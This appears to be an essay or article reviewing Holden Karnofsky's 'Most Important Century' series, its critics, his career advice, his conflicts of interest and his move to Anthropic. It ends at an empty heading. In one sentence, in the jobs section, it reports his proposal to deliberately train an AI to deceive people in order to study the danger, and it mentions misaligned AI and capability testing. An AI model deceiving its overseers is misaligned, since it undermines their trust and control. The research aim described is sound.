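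## Criticism of the reasoning and the style (2021 to 2023)

Ruby, a moderator of LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, introduced Karnofsky's posts there as perhaps the most compelling case anyone had written that we live in an exceptionally important time. Spencer Becker-Kahn, who had read the drafts in Oxford, couldn't understand why so many clever people agreed. In 2023 he published a long essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that Karnofsky persuades his readers without ever stating a claim precise enough to check.

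Becker-Kahn complains that Karnofsky states his claims too loosely for anyone to say what would count as a mistake, and he doesn't look for mistakes in the forecasts themselves. A critic has to pick a definition and put the points in order before criticizing the result, as MacAskill had to with Parfit's remarks about the hinge of history. Few people will go to that trouble for an argument they already find unconvincing, and the author may take their silence for approval.

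### What "most important" commits Karnofsky to

Becker-Kahn wants either a quantity called importance that one could estimate for each century, or a test that a century passes or fails. The roadmap that opens the series provides neither. In a footnote, Karnofsky refers readers to an appendix for the details of the title and adds that most of them probably won't find it interesting. It is strange to leave these details to an appendix when the claim contains a superlative.

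The appendix didn't satisfy Becker-Kahn either. In it, Karnofsky calls this the most important century for humanity "due to" a transition after which humans are no longer the main force in the world. Becker-Kahn objects that this mixes the definition with the argument, as if someone called 4 the most important number because it equals 2 + 2. That's a fair criticism of the wording, but a few lines later in Cold Takes, Karnofsky says the century would be the best opportunity humans will have to influence a large future that comes after them. That lets a critic compare centuries by how much the people in each can do to shape what follows.

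So a usable standard exists, but Karnofsky hardly uses it. He compares this century with earlier ones in a two-sentence footnote, where he says that people's past actions also affected the future, but far more chaotically. He doesn't mention the obvious rival, the twentieth century, when a nuclear war could have prevented any of this from happening.

A passage about bacteria in the same appendix supports Becker-Kahn's case. Karnofsky suggests that if the first bacteria could have talked, one might have said it was living in the most important five billion years. Somebody in the Scientific Revolution might have claimed the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 the most important decade. He adds that they could all be right. This is possible because each period contains the next, but it also makes the claim weaker than it sounds, since anyone who lives before a great change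 can name a period long enough to include it. A claim about a century is informative only when we compare that century with others, as Becker-Kahn asked.

He also objects to "could", since Karnofsky has written elsewhere in favour of putting probabilities on beliefs. Karnofsky does give numbers, but those for the claim in the title come late. In the PDF of the series, his odds for transformative AI are on page 4, his odds for the two parts of the title's claim are on page 103, and the combined 15 to 30 per cent is on page 105. In the roadmap, Cold Takes applies "a good chance" both to humans losing their place as the main force in the world and to their successors filling the galaxy with stable civilisations. By Karnofsky's later figures, the successors have about a 1 in 6 chance of doing so, which may be plenty to worry about, but few people would call it a good chance.

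According to Becker-Kahn, many people will agree that this could be the most important century because the claim is vague in this way, and far fewer would accept any precise version of it. One could test this by asking readers how likely they think each version is.

Two of Karnofsky's defenders unintentionally provide some evidence. One told Becker-Kahn that the claim is hard to define but that "we all kind of get the intention". The other, answering a different critic, restated it more exactly as the claim that, in roughly this century, humanity will probably face a high risk of extinction or permanent ruin, and will also develop technology that could remove almost all the known risks of that kind. This is close to the view in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but it matches neither of Karnofsky's definitions. His first definition would still apply if digital people displaced humans peacefully,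 without any period of danger. So at least one sympathetic reader had agreed with a claim that Karnofsky didn't make.

Becker-Kahn finds the same looseness in the opening post, where Karnofsky says that settling the galaxy in 100,000 years is the same as his own view "in the scheme of things". If the argument depends on this technology, it should matter which of the next thousand centuries produces it, and if it doesn't, it is odd to discuss the technology at such length.

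A commenter offered a clearer version of what Karnofsky probably meant. The commenter noted that people dismiss his view because it puts us at a suspiciously special time. But settlement 100,000 years from now would also put us at a special time, and nobody thinks this refutes the idea of settlement on that timescale, so the objection shouldn't refute Karnofsky's view either.

This is better than the original, but the two cases differ by a factor of a thousand. In a civilisation that lasts ten million centuries, the chance of being somewhere in the first thousand is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of being in one particular century is 1 in 10,000,000. A sceptic can consistently accept the first coincidence and reject the second. Becker-Kahn's question does have an answer, though readers have to work it out themselves. Only Karnofsky's second meaning, about all intelligent life in the galaxy,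 requires anyone to settle the galaxy.

The end of the appendix exasperates Becker-Kahn most. There, Karnofsky says his general idea would still be importantly right if the title were wrong, for instance because we live in a simulation. Becker-Kahn wonders what the series was for if Karnofsky never needed its main claim to be true. Karnofsky kept using the phrase, including in a 2023 post on how governments could help with the most important century, but critics of it can expect the reply that it was only a wake-up call. Becker-Kahn suspects a fundraiser's habit of overselling. The charge is odd because Karnofsky's job was to give money away, though he was certainly trying to attract attention.

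Karnofsky's fallback position is more reasonable than Becker-Kahn allows. His forecast of AI doesn't depend on the title, and the forecast is the part that should affect people's plans. But if he mainly wants to defend the forecast, he chose a title that leads readers to argue about whether this century is the most important one instead.

### Wild claims and vivid details

Karnofsky often tells readers how strange his thesis is. Becker-Kahn calls this a common rhetorical device, as in "What I'm about to say might sound crazy, but...". Once a writer has warned readers that a claim sounds crazy, they feel they can't reject it for that reason. Becker-Kahn thinks a writer who wants readers to weigh a claim carefully has something of a duty to avoid such language.

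The post on the burden of proof is a partial defence, because Karnofsky treats the feeling that his claim is "too wild" as an objection he has to answer. We doubt someone who says that their start-up will be the next Google, or that college will be obsolete in ten years, because almost no start-up becomes Google and college has lasted for centuries. Karnofsky says that whoever makes such a claim must show what is different this time, and he accepts the same burden for his own. This gives readers a method for doubting him, which suggests that he wasn't only trying to disarm them.

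Karnofsky is less careful in his summary of the series on Cold Takes, where he tells people who find the claims too wild that we live in a wild time and "should be ready for anything". He is using the strangeness of the times as a reason to believe the claims, and Becker-Kahn is right that general strangeness can't support a particular forecast. But Becker-Kahn goes too far in suggesting that Karnofsky's emphasis on wildness amounts to admitting a bias towards surprising ideas, because Karnofsky says the wildness put him off for years.

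Becker-Kahn also worries about the series' appeal to idealistic young people looking for a purpose. It's more exciting to share Karnofsky's view of the future than to say, after careful consideration, that it seems too unlikely. Karnofsky tries to discourage excitement. He says he isn't advocating glee about filling the galaxy, and that the thought of living in the most important century makes him "somewhat want to vomit". But the same summary compares the world to an aeroplane speeding down a runway while the passengers discuss how to arrange their seat belts. Whatever Karnofsky intended, the comparison flatters readers who accept it, because it places them among the few looking out of the window.

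The details in the series may have a similar effect. Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because everything in the original story must still happen, along with the new detail. But it often makes the story feel more probable, because the story becomes easier to picture. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and Becker-Kahn thinks it makes the series more persuasive. Galactic settlements, digital people and explosive economic growth all sound like features of a very important century, and a reader may not notice how many of them have to occur together.

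Karnofsky doesn't make this mistake in his own odds, which fall from two-thirds to a third and then to a sixth as he adds conditions. Many of his details are also alternatives. Digital people, misaligned AI or something else could displace humans, and each alternative raises the probability of displacement. If digital people and misaligned AI each had a 25 per cent chance of being the thing that displaced us, the chance that one of them would do so would be 50 per cent. The fallacy is more of a danger with lock-in, which needs several things to happen in turn. Karnofsky also illustrates lock-in with some of his most memorable images, such as a virtual world that resets itself whenever a dictator is about to fall.

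### Why winning every argument isn't enough

Becker-Kahn borrows his most general point from the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

If 1,000 people start reading the argument, and a tenth of those who reach each step reject that step and stop, then 100 leave at the first step, 90 at the second, 81 at the third, and so on. About 349 accept all ten steps and believe the conclusion. These believers can explain to any of the other 651 why that person's objection is mistaken, and nine out of ten people who have considered the step will agree with the believers. They can therefore win every one of these arguments even though their conclusion is more likely to be false than true.

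Trammell adds that people don't leave entirely at random. How convincing an argument seems depends on its real strength plus some error in either direction. The people who stay for the later rounds will tend to be those whose errors favoured the argument early on. So most people who know a case in depth may believe it, even though most randomly chosen people would reject it if they had to hear all of it. Becker-Kahn concludes that we should give some weight to popular disagreement, including that of people who never bothered to engage.

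The result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. If each of the ten steps has a 99 per cent chance, the conclusion has about a 90 per cent chance, but at 80 per cent a step it has about 11 per cent. Splitting a claim into enough steps can also make almost any claim look unlikely, especially if people are reluctant to give any step 99 per cent and forget that the claim may come true by more than one route. Karnofsky multiplies only three numbers to get his own odds for the grander meaning of his title, but each number covers a lot of argument, and a reader could reasonably doubt several parts of it.

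Open Philanthropy had reduced the problem by paying experts to review its reports, since paid reviewers don't drop out when they stop being convinced. But each expert reviewed only one report, so they checked individual steps of the argument rather than the whole. Trammell's remedy would be to pay people, chosen without regard to their views, to read the whole series and then give their odds.

Noosphere89 (2025) raised Trammell's point again in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, posting it to LessWrong and applying it to AI risk. Noosphere89 argues that in fields where a few people are far more capable than the rest, outsiders can't easily tell a small group that has noticed something early from one that has fooled itself.

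Another user, Raemon, replied that they had held back for a while from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because a clever arguer might make a false case sound true. Over about four years, Raemon read the critics, including Robin Hanson, and found that they didn't seem to understand the main points. Assessing the critics' arguments is better than counting how many people take each side. But Raemon had heard the case for AI risk many times before judging the critics, and Trammell's filter would make critics look weak to anyone in that position. Noosphere89 replied that bad criticism counts in favour of a claim, but only a little, because the filter is so hard to remove.

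The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, added that a movement with an off-putting first stage will hear fewer objections to its later stages. Email scammers use implausible openings on purpose, so that only the most credulous people reply. Karnofsky wasn't running a scam, and he said he wanted critics. But he put his post about the galaxy first, so a reader who found it silly and stopped there would have missed the forecasts, where a sceptic could have been most useful.

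### Blog posts and the standard of rigour

Forum readers voted Becker-Kahn's essay up to 122 points, but several thought it applied the wrong standard. One said that Karnofsky was writing accessible blog posts and wasn't aiming for a carefully reasoned philosophy paper. The same commenter wanted Becker-Kahn to build the strongest case for the most important century and then explain why it fails.

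Becker-Kahn had partly answered this in the essay. People who doubt the case for AI risk are often told that they haven't engaged with the arguments, and he thinks this holds them to a higher standard of clarity than the arguments have to meet. In his view, someone who finds a claim unconvincing and can't see how to improve it has little reason to write a better version for its author. Another commenter agreed that the burden was on Karnofsky, because he was asking people to move so far from their starting odds. When a third commenter asked Becker-Kahn how he would have written the series, he said he could hardly imagine holding his opinion of the posts and still writing them.

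The defence that these are blog posts is weaker than it looks, because a blog post can be precise without being hard to read. Karnofsky could have opened by saying he saw a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this century was humanity's best opportunity to shape what comes after it, which readers could understand without training in philosophy. By 2023, readers also weren't treating the series as casual writing. Courses had assigned parts of it, and one commenter pointed out that Karnofsky's blog presents it as the core of his writing on AI.

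Becker-Kahn calls it almost ridiculous to suggest that Karnofsky had examined his thesis with "as much rigour as possible". A commenter went back to the original passage, where Karnofsky says that his work at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy taught him to be open to strange possibilities "while critically examining them with as much rigor as possible", and that he has invested a lot in examining this thesis. He doesn't say that the posts themselves are as rigorous as possible. Another reader, who had repeated the charge in that form, corrected their comment.

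Becker-Kahn replied that his paraphrase was fair because Karnofsky plainly implies that he examined the thesis rigorously. He added that he had deliberately avoided saying that Karnofsky claimed to have written it up rigorously. He suspects Karnofsky of wanting readers to trust that years of rigorous thought lie behind the posts, but also to forgive anything vague because they are only blog posts.

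Becker-Kahn's wording is defensible, but he judges how rigorously the argument was examined from the posts, which only summarise that work. Much of the rigour, if it exists, is in hundreds of pages of technical reports on timelines and growth, which he doesn't assess. His criticism is stronger on lock-in, on which nobody at Open Philanthropy had written a report, and on the meaning of "most important", which gets only a short appendix. For those parts, the posts are most of what there is to examine.

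One reader offered a kinder explanation of the vagueness. This reader usually found Karnofsky clear but was also confused by the argument, and guessed that he was answering objections from Hanson and other economists without first explaining them. This seems at least as likely as a deliberate rhetorical strategy, and Becker-Kahn says he isn't accusing Karnofsky of dishonesty. Either way, the vagueness would have been hardest on the newcomers for whom Karnofsky wrote the series, since they hadn't followed the earlier debate.

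### Why no later century could matter more

An essay prize entry from July 2022 disputes the title more directly. The essay accepts that several profound technologies may arrive this century but denies that this makes it the most important one. It argues that each century since the scientific revolution has been the most important so far, so anyone who claims that no later century will matter more needs to explain why progress should stop or why nothing wilder could follow. Without that explanation, the essay says, Karnofsky is offering a prophecy and not a prediction, because what happens later depends on choices nobody has made and knowledge nobody has yet.

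The critical essay is right that a long list of impressive technologies doesn't answer the question, but Karnofsky also offers the one-off handover from humans and lock-in as an explanation. The essay would have been stronger if it had argued that lock-in is unlikely.

The essay scored only 3 points on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader who preferred Karnofsky's case voted for it anyway and urged others to explain their objections instead of silently voting it down. This reader noted that Karnofsky could work on such topics full-time and test his drafts on others who did the same. On another forum, a commenter called the title a tautology, arguing that the most important century for people alive now is the one they can affect, and that in 200 years the answer will be the twenty-third. On that reading, Karnofsky would be right but would have nothing to argue for, and his claim wouldn't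 help a donor decide whether to spend money now or save it.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a deeper problem with the idea that danger makes a century important. Suppose every century, including this one, carries a 20 per cent risk of ending civilisation. Civilisation would then last about four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on). If we removed all the risk from this century and none from later ones, the average would rise by one century, to five.

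If the risk in each century is r, the expected number of centuries is (1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk raises it to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century whatever the value of r. So a high risk today doesn't by itself make today's decisions worth billions of years. They are worth that much only if the risk also falls to a very low level later and stays there, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis.

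Karnofsky's stable galactic civilisation would meet this condition, which is another reason his grander claims depend so heavily on lock-in. His more modest claim, that humans may lose their central place this century, doesn't depend on lock-in.

Thorstad also rejects the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI able to improve itself would quickly become far more intelligent than people. In a 2024 paper aimed at the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, he argues that the hypothesis requires implausibly fast and sustained growth, since ideas get harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. This argument bears on Karnofsky's case because PASTA relies on a similar feedback loop, though Karnofsky needs only a large acceleration in science, not a mind vastly superior to ours. When Greenberg interviewed him about the series in August 2025, the episode's questions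 included why each researcher produces less as a field matures and whether many AI systems could speed research up again.

### Doubts from outside the movement

In March 2022, Karnofsky emailed the economist Tyler Cowen, who was sceptical, to make his case. Cowen published the email on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) and pointed his readers to the series. In it, Karnofsky says his view rests on several lines of evidence and doesn't depend much on exactly how fast computing gets cheaper. He also warns that it could be very bad if people like Cowen keep treating a rapid transition as a remote possibility until it has plainly begun. He compares the situation to early January 2020, when nobody could be sure about COVID but there was already enough information to be on high alert.

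The comparison explains why it can be worth acting before you are sure. But an outbreak that will become a pandemic looks much like one that will fizzle out, so Cowen can't use the comparison to work out which kind AI resembles. Karnofsky also hoped that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, would help settle some of the disagreement, though he expected transformative AI itself to be a hard subject for them.

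Cowen found a different reason for doubt when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund paid for work on risks to humanity's survival, collapsed in November 2022. He observed that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had foreseen the risk to the fund itself, and said this made him doubt that such people could predict far more complex and distant dangers. Griffes (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, quotes him in a discussion of a Vox article on the same theme by Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic who had proposed reforms to the movement. Jan Kulveit replied in that discussion that large investors with billions at stake had missed the problem too. Griffes answered that effective altruists had known FTX's founder for years, and that their whole project assumes they can work things out better than established institutions.

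The collapse has little bearing on Karnofsky's odds, which depend on the cost of computing rather than on anyone's judgement of a businessman, but it gives outsiders a reason to discount the movement's confidence in its own foresight.

Cremer's article also links to Cold Takes as an example of an "often-incomprehensible fantasy about the future". A commenter who sympathised with much of the article thought this was unfair, because Karnofsky presents his ideas very clearly whether or not you agree with them. Griffes also found it uncharitable, but suggested that Cremer might have been thinking of Karnofsky's own descriptions of his thesis as wacky and the future as radically unfamiliar. Karnofsky had meant these descriptions to reassure sceptics.

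Cremer objects more convincingly that arguments about the distant future can't be verified. This applies to Karnofsky's discussion of a civilisation that stays stable for billions of years, since nobody now alive could find out whether he was right. It applies much less to his AI forecasts, because he gave dates for them, the earliest being 2036.

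## Karnofsky's advice to readers and his move to Anthropic (2021 to 2026)

In *Call to Vigilance*, the last post in the series, Karnofsky asks readers to stay alert. He says writers usually close with a "call to action", but for most readers he can't yet tell which of many possible actions would help and which would do harm. He suggests that readers learn about AI and national security policy and move their careers in that direction when a chance comes up. He also encourages them to meet others with the same interest, and thinks the effective altruism community is the best place to do it.

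Karnofsky makes one concrete request. In his "day job", he or a colleague is often looking for a particular kind of person, perhaps to fill a job with a grantee, and he asks readers who might fit to submit their details on a form. The series therefore also helped to recruit staff for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. 80,000 Hours openly introduced the series as an attempt to explain part of the worldview behind Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants and to encourage more people to join in.

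### Caution or competition

The post before it, Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, explains why Karnofsky's advice was so limited. He describes two ways of thinking about the problem that often lead to opposite recommendations.

People who favour "caution" think the worst outcomes come from building PASTA too fast or too carelessly. Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI. The second worst is a world in which rival countries or coalitions use advanced AI and digital people to outgrow one another, and perhaps go to war. A negotiated settlement would be better, and a long period of reflection before anybody did anything irreversible would be best. Someone who accepts this ranking might work to build trust between the great powers, or discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI.

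People who favour "competition" care most about who develops transformative AI first. They might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up AI companies whose leaders seem wise.

Karnofsky took both views seriously but feared that people would overrate competition. He thought people get more excited about helping the good guys win, and are too sure who the good guys are. He also pointed out that speeding up a favoured company's work tends to be "lucrative, exciting and naturally easy to feel energy for". By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic.

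Much depends on how hard it is to build AI that doesn't develop dangerous aims of its own. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that this problem would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. He says this disagreement often makes it very hard to tell whether an action, such as starting a new AI lab, improves the odds of a good outcome.

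He was more confident about four kinds of work: technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, helping governments and societies become "nicer", and spreading these ideas while building communities around them. He was less sure about donations, and said that even $1 trillion sent to the right place wouldn't let everyone stop worrying.

Open Philanthropy was already funding most of the work on this list. In 2021 it funded alignment research at Redwood Research, work on strategic questions at two policy centres, and the spread of ideas through Rational Animations. Its grants matched the advice about making governments nicer least closely. The overall match suggests that Karnofsky meant what he wrote, since a funder ought to pay for what he thinks will help. But the grants and the advice came from the same judgement, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

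### Jobs, messages and company rules

By early 2023, Karnofsky had settled on four things that could reduce the danger: alignment research, stronger security, monitored safety standards, and AI companies that are both successful and careful. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* acknowledges that the last is "highly controversial", and that many of his intended readers assumed it would do more harm than good.

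Karnofsky then wrote separate posts for different readers. Chartable's *Cold Takes Audio* dates the post on spreading messages to 25 January 2023 and describes it as advice for anyone with an audience, even a small one. He worried that publicity about powerful AI could easily persuade people that they should be the ones to build it.

Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* followed on 10 February. It recommends research and engineering on AI safety, and says information security may be just as important, because someone who stole a powerful system could use it without its developer's precautions. Karnofsky also wanted more people to find out how dangerous AI might become. They could deliberately train a system to deceive people, much as medical researchers give mice cancer to study treatments.

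Karnofsky also suggests forecasting, political campaigns and advising governments. He advises against a "time to be a hero" attitude and thinks people should stay out of AI jobs until they find a good fit. He says readers with money to give might invest it in something likely to grow if AI improves, and donate it when better opportunities appear.

He was more hesitant about ordinary jobs at AI companies. He thought it "a pretty reasonable take" that such work does harm by speeding up dangerous technology. But he set out the case for joining a "Company X" that might handle powerful AI more carefully than its rivals and use it to reduce the risks. He said that whether this justifies speeding up the technology depends on what you think of Company X.

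Several of these paths involved Open Philanthropy or its grantees. Karnofsky points readers interested in government work to Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowships and to fellowships at RAND, an American research organisation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The post praises the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another grantee, for its work on AI in other countries.

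Ten days later, Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help* on Cold Takes. He asks companies to work with outside safety researchers and to agree in advance which abilities would make a system dangerous. He also asks them to decide when they would stop training more powerful models, and to choose employees and investors who could accept such a costly decision. He recommends legal structures that let directors put humanity ahead of profit, such as a public benefit corporation (as Anthropic is) or a company controlled by a non-profit (as OpenAI then was).

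He also asks for less publicity: "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." He is less enthusiastic about releasing models openly or stopping people from using them to make pornography, and he generally doesn't want companies to press governments to pay more attention to AI.

Karnofsky said in the jobs post that he wouldn't have many tangible recommendations for governments yet, but he hoped that voluntary company standards would gradually turn into regulation and treaties.

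Karnofsky gave more specific advice on 18 January 2024 in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, which recommends roles at the UK AI Safety Institute, fellowships leading to policy jobs in Washington, and safety work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He chose organisations with a strong focus on AI and at least ten vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, then added METR, a smaller group that tests AI systems, because he advised it. Selecting by these criteria made it harder to favour Anthropic, though he says the result was close to what he would have chosen anyway.

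Many of these jobs would support one plan. Researchers would test whether an AI could, for example, explain how to build a biological weapon. If it could, its developer would have to prevent people from using it that way and protect it from thieves. If nobody knew how to make a system safe, the developer would have to stop. Karnofsky hoped that governments would eventually enforce such rules around the world. His later career followed this plan.

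### The OpenAI grant

Karnofsky had tried to influence an AI company long before he advised readers to consider doing so. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with one other member. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy.

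He stayed on the board until 2021, when he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to launch Anthropic.

When Patel raised the possibility that the grant had done harm, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, which is bad, all else being equal. But he said OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the dangers than whatever company would have taken its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable". He wanted people to judge the company separately from the grant, since much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He didn't mention in his answer that his wife had worked at OpenAI.

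In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky accepted that a company building ever more powerful models poses big risks to the world, and that OpenAI's products had already increased those risks through hype and acceleration. But he added that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and, he thought, never crucial to it. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* likewise says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would have been happy to have Open Philanthropy involved but didn't need the deal. One contributor describes Karnofsky as making room for safety concerns on the board and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them.

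If OpenAI could easily have done without the money, the grant probably did little to speed it up. The grant's value then depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky achieved as a director. He says he can't freely share what he learned on the board or through his marriage to a former employee, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the case for the grant.

### From grantmaker to Anthropic employee

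Three days after publishing his advice to AI companies, Karnofsky announced that he would take leave from Open Philanthropy from 8 March 2023. Karnofsky (2023) writes in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within the decade at no more than 50 per cent, but found that too high for comfort. He wanted to help write safety standards that the main AI companies would adopt. He had also never meant to run one organisation forever, and had been discussing his eventual departure with Berger and the donors since 2018.

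One reader was surprised that Karnofsky expected to do more good this way than by running the field's largest funder. Moskovitz wrote that he was "frankly somewhat relieved", because few people had Karnofsky's knowledge of AI safety and they could use it more directly.

Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in July 2023 and became its Director of AI Strategy. He left on 29 April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer had much to do with grants, but people might still think he did. He thought his marriage made this confusion worse for Open Philanthropy, and he wanted to get away from the "power dynamics" of philanthropy. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time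 being.

In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credits Karnofsky with doing far more than anyone else to establish the organisation's "culture, values, voice, and institutional views", and with leading it to put much more weight on global catastrophes.

Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more dangerous. In 2021 he had mostly asked readers to wait and prepare, but in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on and said almost anyone could now find a way to use their skills.

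### What he disclosed

The family connection is older than Anthropic or OpenAI. When Karnofsky left for Carnegie, Moskovitz thanked Daniela Amodei for "luring him to San Francisco" about fourteen years earlier for his first meeting with the donors. Karnofsky also thanks her in the series' acknowledgements for reading his earliest drafts.

Karnofsky disclosed his ties to Anthropic early. When it was a new company, he told an interviewer that his wife was its president, that they had equity, and that he was "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be". His written disclosures became fuller over time.

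| Date | Where | What he disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Acknowledgements to the series | Thanks "my wife Daniela Amodei", without naming her company |
| February 2023 | Footnote to his advice for AI companies | She works at Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI, and "has equity in both" |
| March 2023 | Forum reply about his leave | She is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and has pledged 80 per cent of her equity in it, though not bindingly |
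| October 2023 | First lines of a post on pausing AI | He is "married to the President of Anthropic" and has a financial interest in both companies |
| January 2024 | Footnote to the list of jobs | The same marriage and financial interests |
| May 2024 | Forum reply about Carnegie | He has "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" |

Karnofsky disclosed some of this in response to readers. He edited one post to say that his wife had equity in Anthropic, which he had expected people to assume, and in OpenAI, which he said he should have included. He has declined to say how much she owns.

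Karnofsky faced the sharpest questions when he moved towards setting standards for AI companies. A Forum user called Ofer pointed out that Amodei and her brother had both become vice-presidents at OpenAI after Karnofsky joined its board. Ofer also said that in 2017, under Karnofsky's leadership, Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees. Ofer warned that companies can easily use self-regulation to look helpful while avoiding real regulation, and that a conflict of interest could bias Karnofsky's judgement without his noticing.

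Karnofsky replied that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing his conflict of interest, and that he might limit himself to giving advice or decide that he couldn't work on standards at all. He also argued that AI companies' employees would take part in these discussions despite having a more direct conflict than his. He joined Anthropic less than two years later.

Adam Scholl, another user, guessed in 2024 that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Karnofsky answered that selling the shares was his wife's decision, that they carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about his wife's company even if she owned none of it. He is right that his loyalty would remain without the shares, but selling them would still have removed the financial risk that Scholl raised.

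### Carlsmith's move

Joe Carlsmith, who had led the team whose research Karnofsky drew on for the series, made a similar move in November 2025. He left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI, Claude, and the document describing how Claude should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, because he expected the instructions companies give their AI to matter more as systems become superhuman. He also wanted to see how a company builds AI after years of writing about it from a distance.

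Carlsmith puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in the double digits, and says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any company try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. The only acceptable justification he sees for trying is that somebody else might build it anyway.

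Karnofsky's argument for joining Anthropic is that the world is probably better off with the company than without it. A leading AI company can study its own models and share evidence of danger, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. Even if the company does more harm than good, he believes one person's work there can still help. He accepts that too many safety researchers may be gathering in one company and that he is adding to the problem.

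He also considers how the job might affect him. He can write about most subjects without permission, but Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there. He intends to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or accept a fall in the value of his shares. He says he was lucky to have formed and published many of his main views before joining an AI company.

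Readers disagreed about whether this was enough. One thought the post read like a full justification for refusing the job and suggested that Carlsmith campaign for an international treaty instead. Another asked on LessWrong why he was comfortable accepting any equity, arguing that someone who helps evaluate Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that Claude is unsafe. Carlsmith's plan to live comfortably without the money reduces that pressure, but declining the equity would have removed it.

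### Whether the ties coloured the advice

Karnofsky's critics argue that, even if he was honest, somebody whose family could make a fortune from an AI company will find it easier to believe that a good AI company can help. His defenders can answer that he disclosed the ties and that his main views predated them.

The dates partly support them. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk since 2015, and Karnofsky published his case for caution more than three years before Anthropic hired him. But his wife had already helped found Anthropic when he wrote the series, and her brother, Dario Amodei, was one of the main influences on the series. Karnofsky's views on AI came before the shares and the job, but not before the friendships and family ties. The dates support Carlsmith more strongly, because he published his report on power-seeking AI years before he had a job or shares at Anthropic.

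*We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) argues that transformative AI could come soon and that the world isn't prepared. Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, everyone would pause AI development immediately. He believes that almost everything he advocates would reduce the value of his wife's Anthropic shares, if it affected them at all.

Yet he spent that year promoting responsible scaling policies, which let companies continue until their systems show signs of danger they can't handle. One reader wondered how far his conflict of interest explained the choice. He had a practical reason, since he couldn't dictate what the world did and some companies were willing to adopt such policies. But bias would be hardest to detect in a judgement about what is realistic, even for Karnofsky himself.

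Karnofsky's advice changed most clearly on careful AI companies. In 2021, he listed speeding up wisely run labs under "competition", the approach he feared people would overrate. By 2023, a successful and careful AI company was one of his four main hopes, because a leading company could warn the world about dangerous systems, make deals with its rivals, or lobby for regulation. He also said that such a company would have to strike a difficult balance between caution and success.

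In his advice to AI companies, Karnofsky suggests asking of any decision they present as good for humanity: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" The question is also useful for judging his own recommendations. A company that only wanted to make money would be unlikely to avoid publicity, publish fewer breakthroughs or support a worldwide pause. But it would welcome the claim that the world needs careful AI companies to succeed, so readers have most reason to seek a second opinion on that claim.

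## The 2021 forecasts compared with what AI could do by December 2026

In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a little over a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, the earliest date in his forecast. That date is still more than nine years away, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. If the 10 per cent were spread evenly over the 15 years, the chance of arrival by now would be only about 3.5 per cent. No change on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened yet, which is what someone who fully agreed with him in 2021 would have expected.

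If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, Karnofsky's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that it would and Davidson's estimate of 8 per cent will look about equally sensible. But Karnofsky also made claims about how AI would learn to do research, what might hold it back and what would follow, and there is now evidence on several of them.

### Proofs and programs

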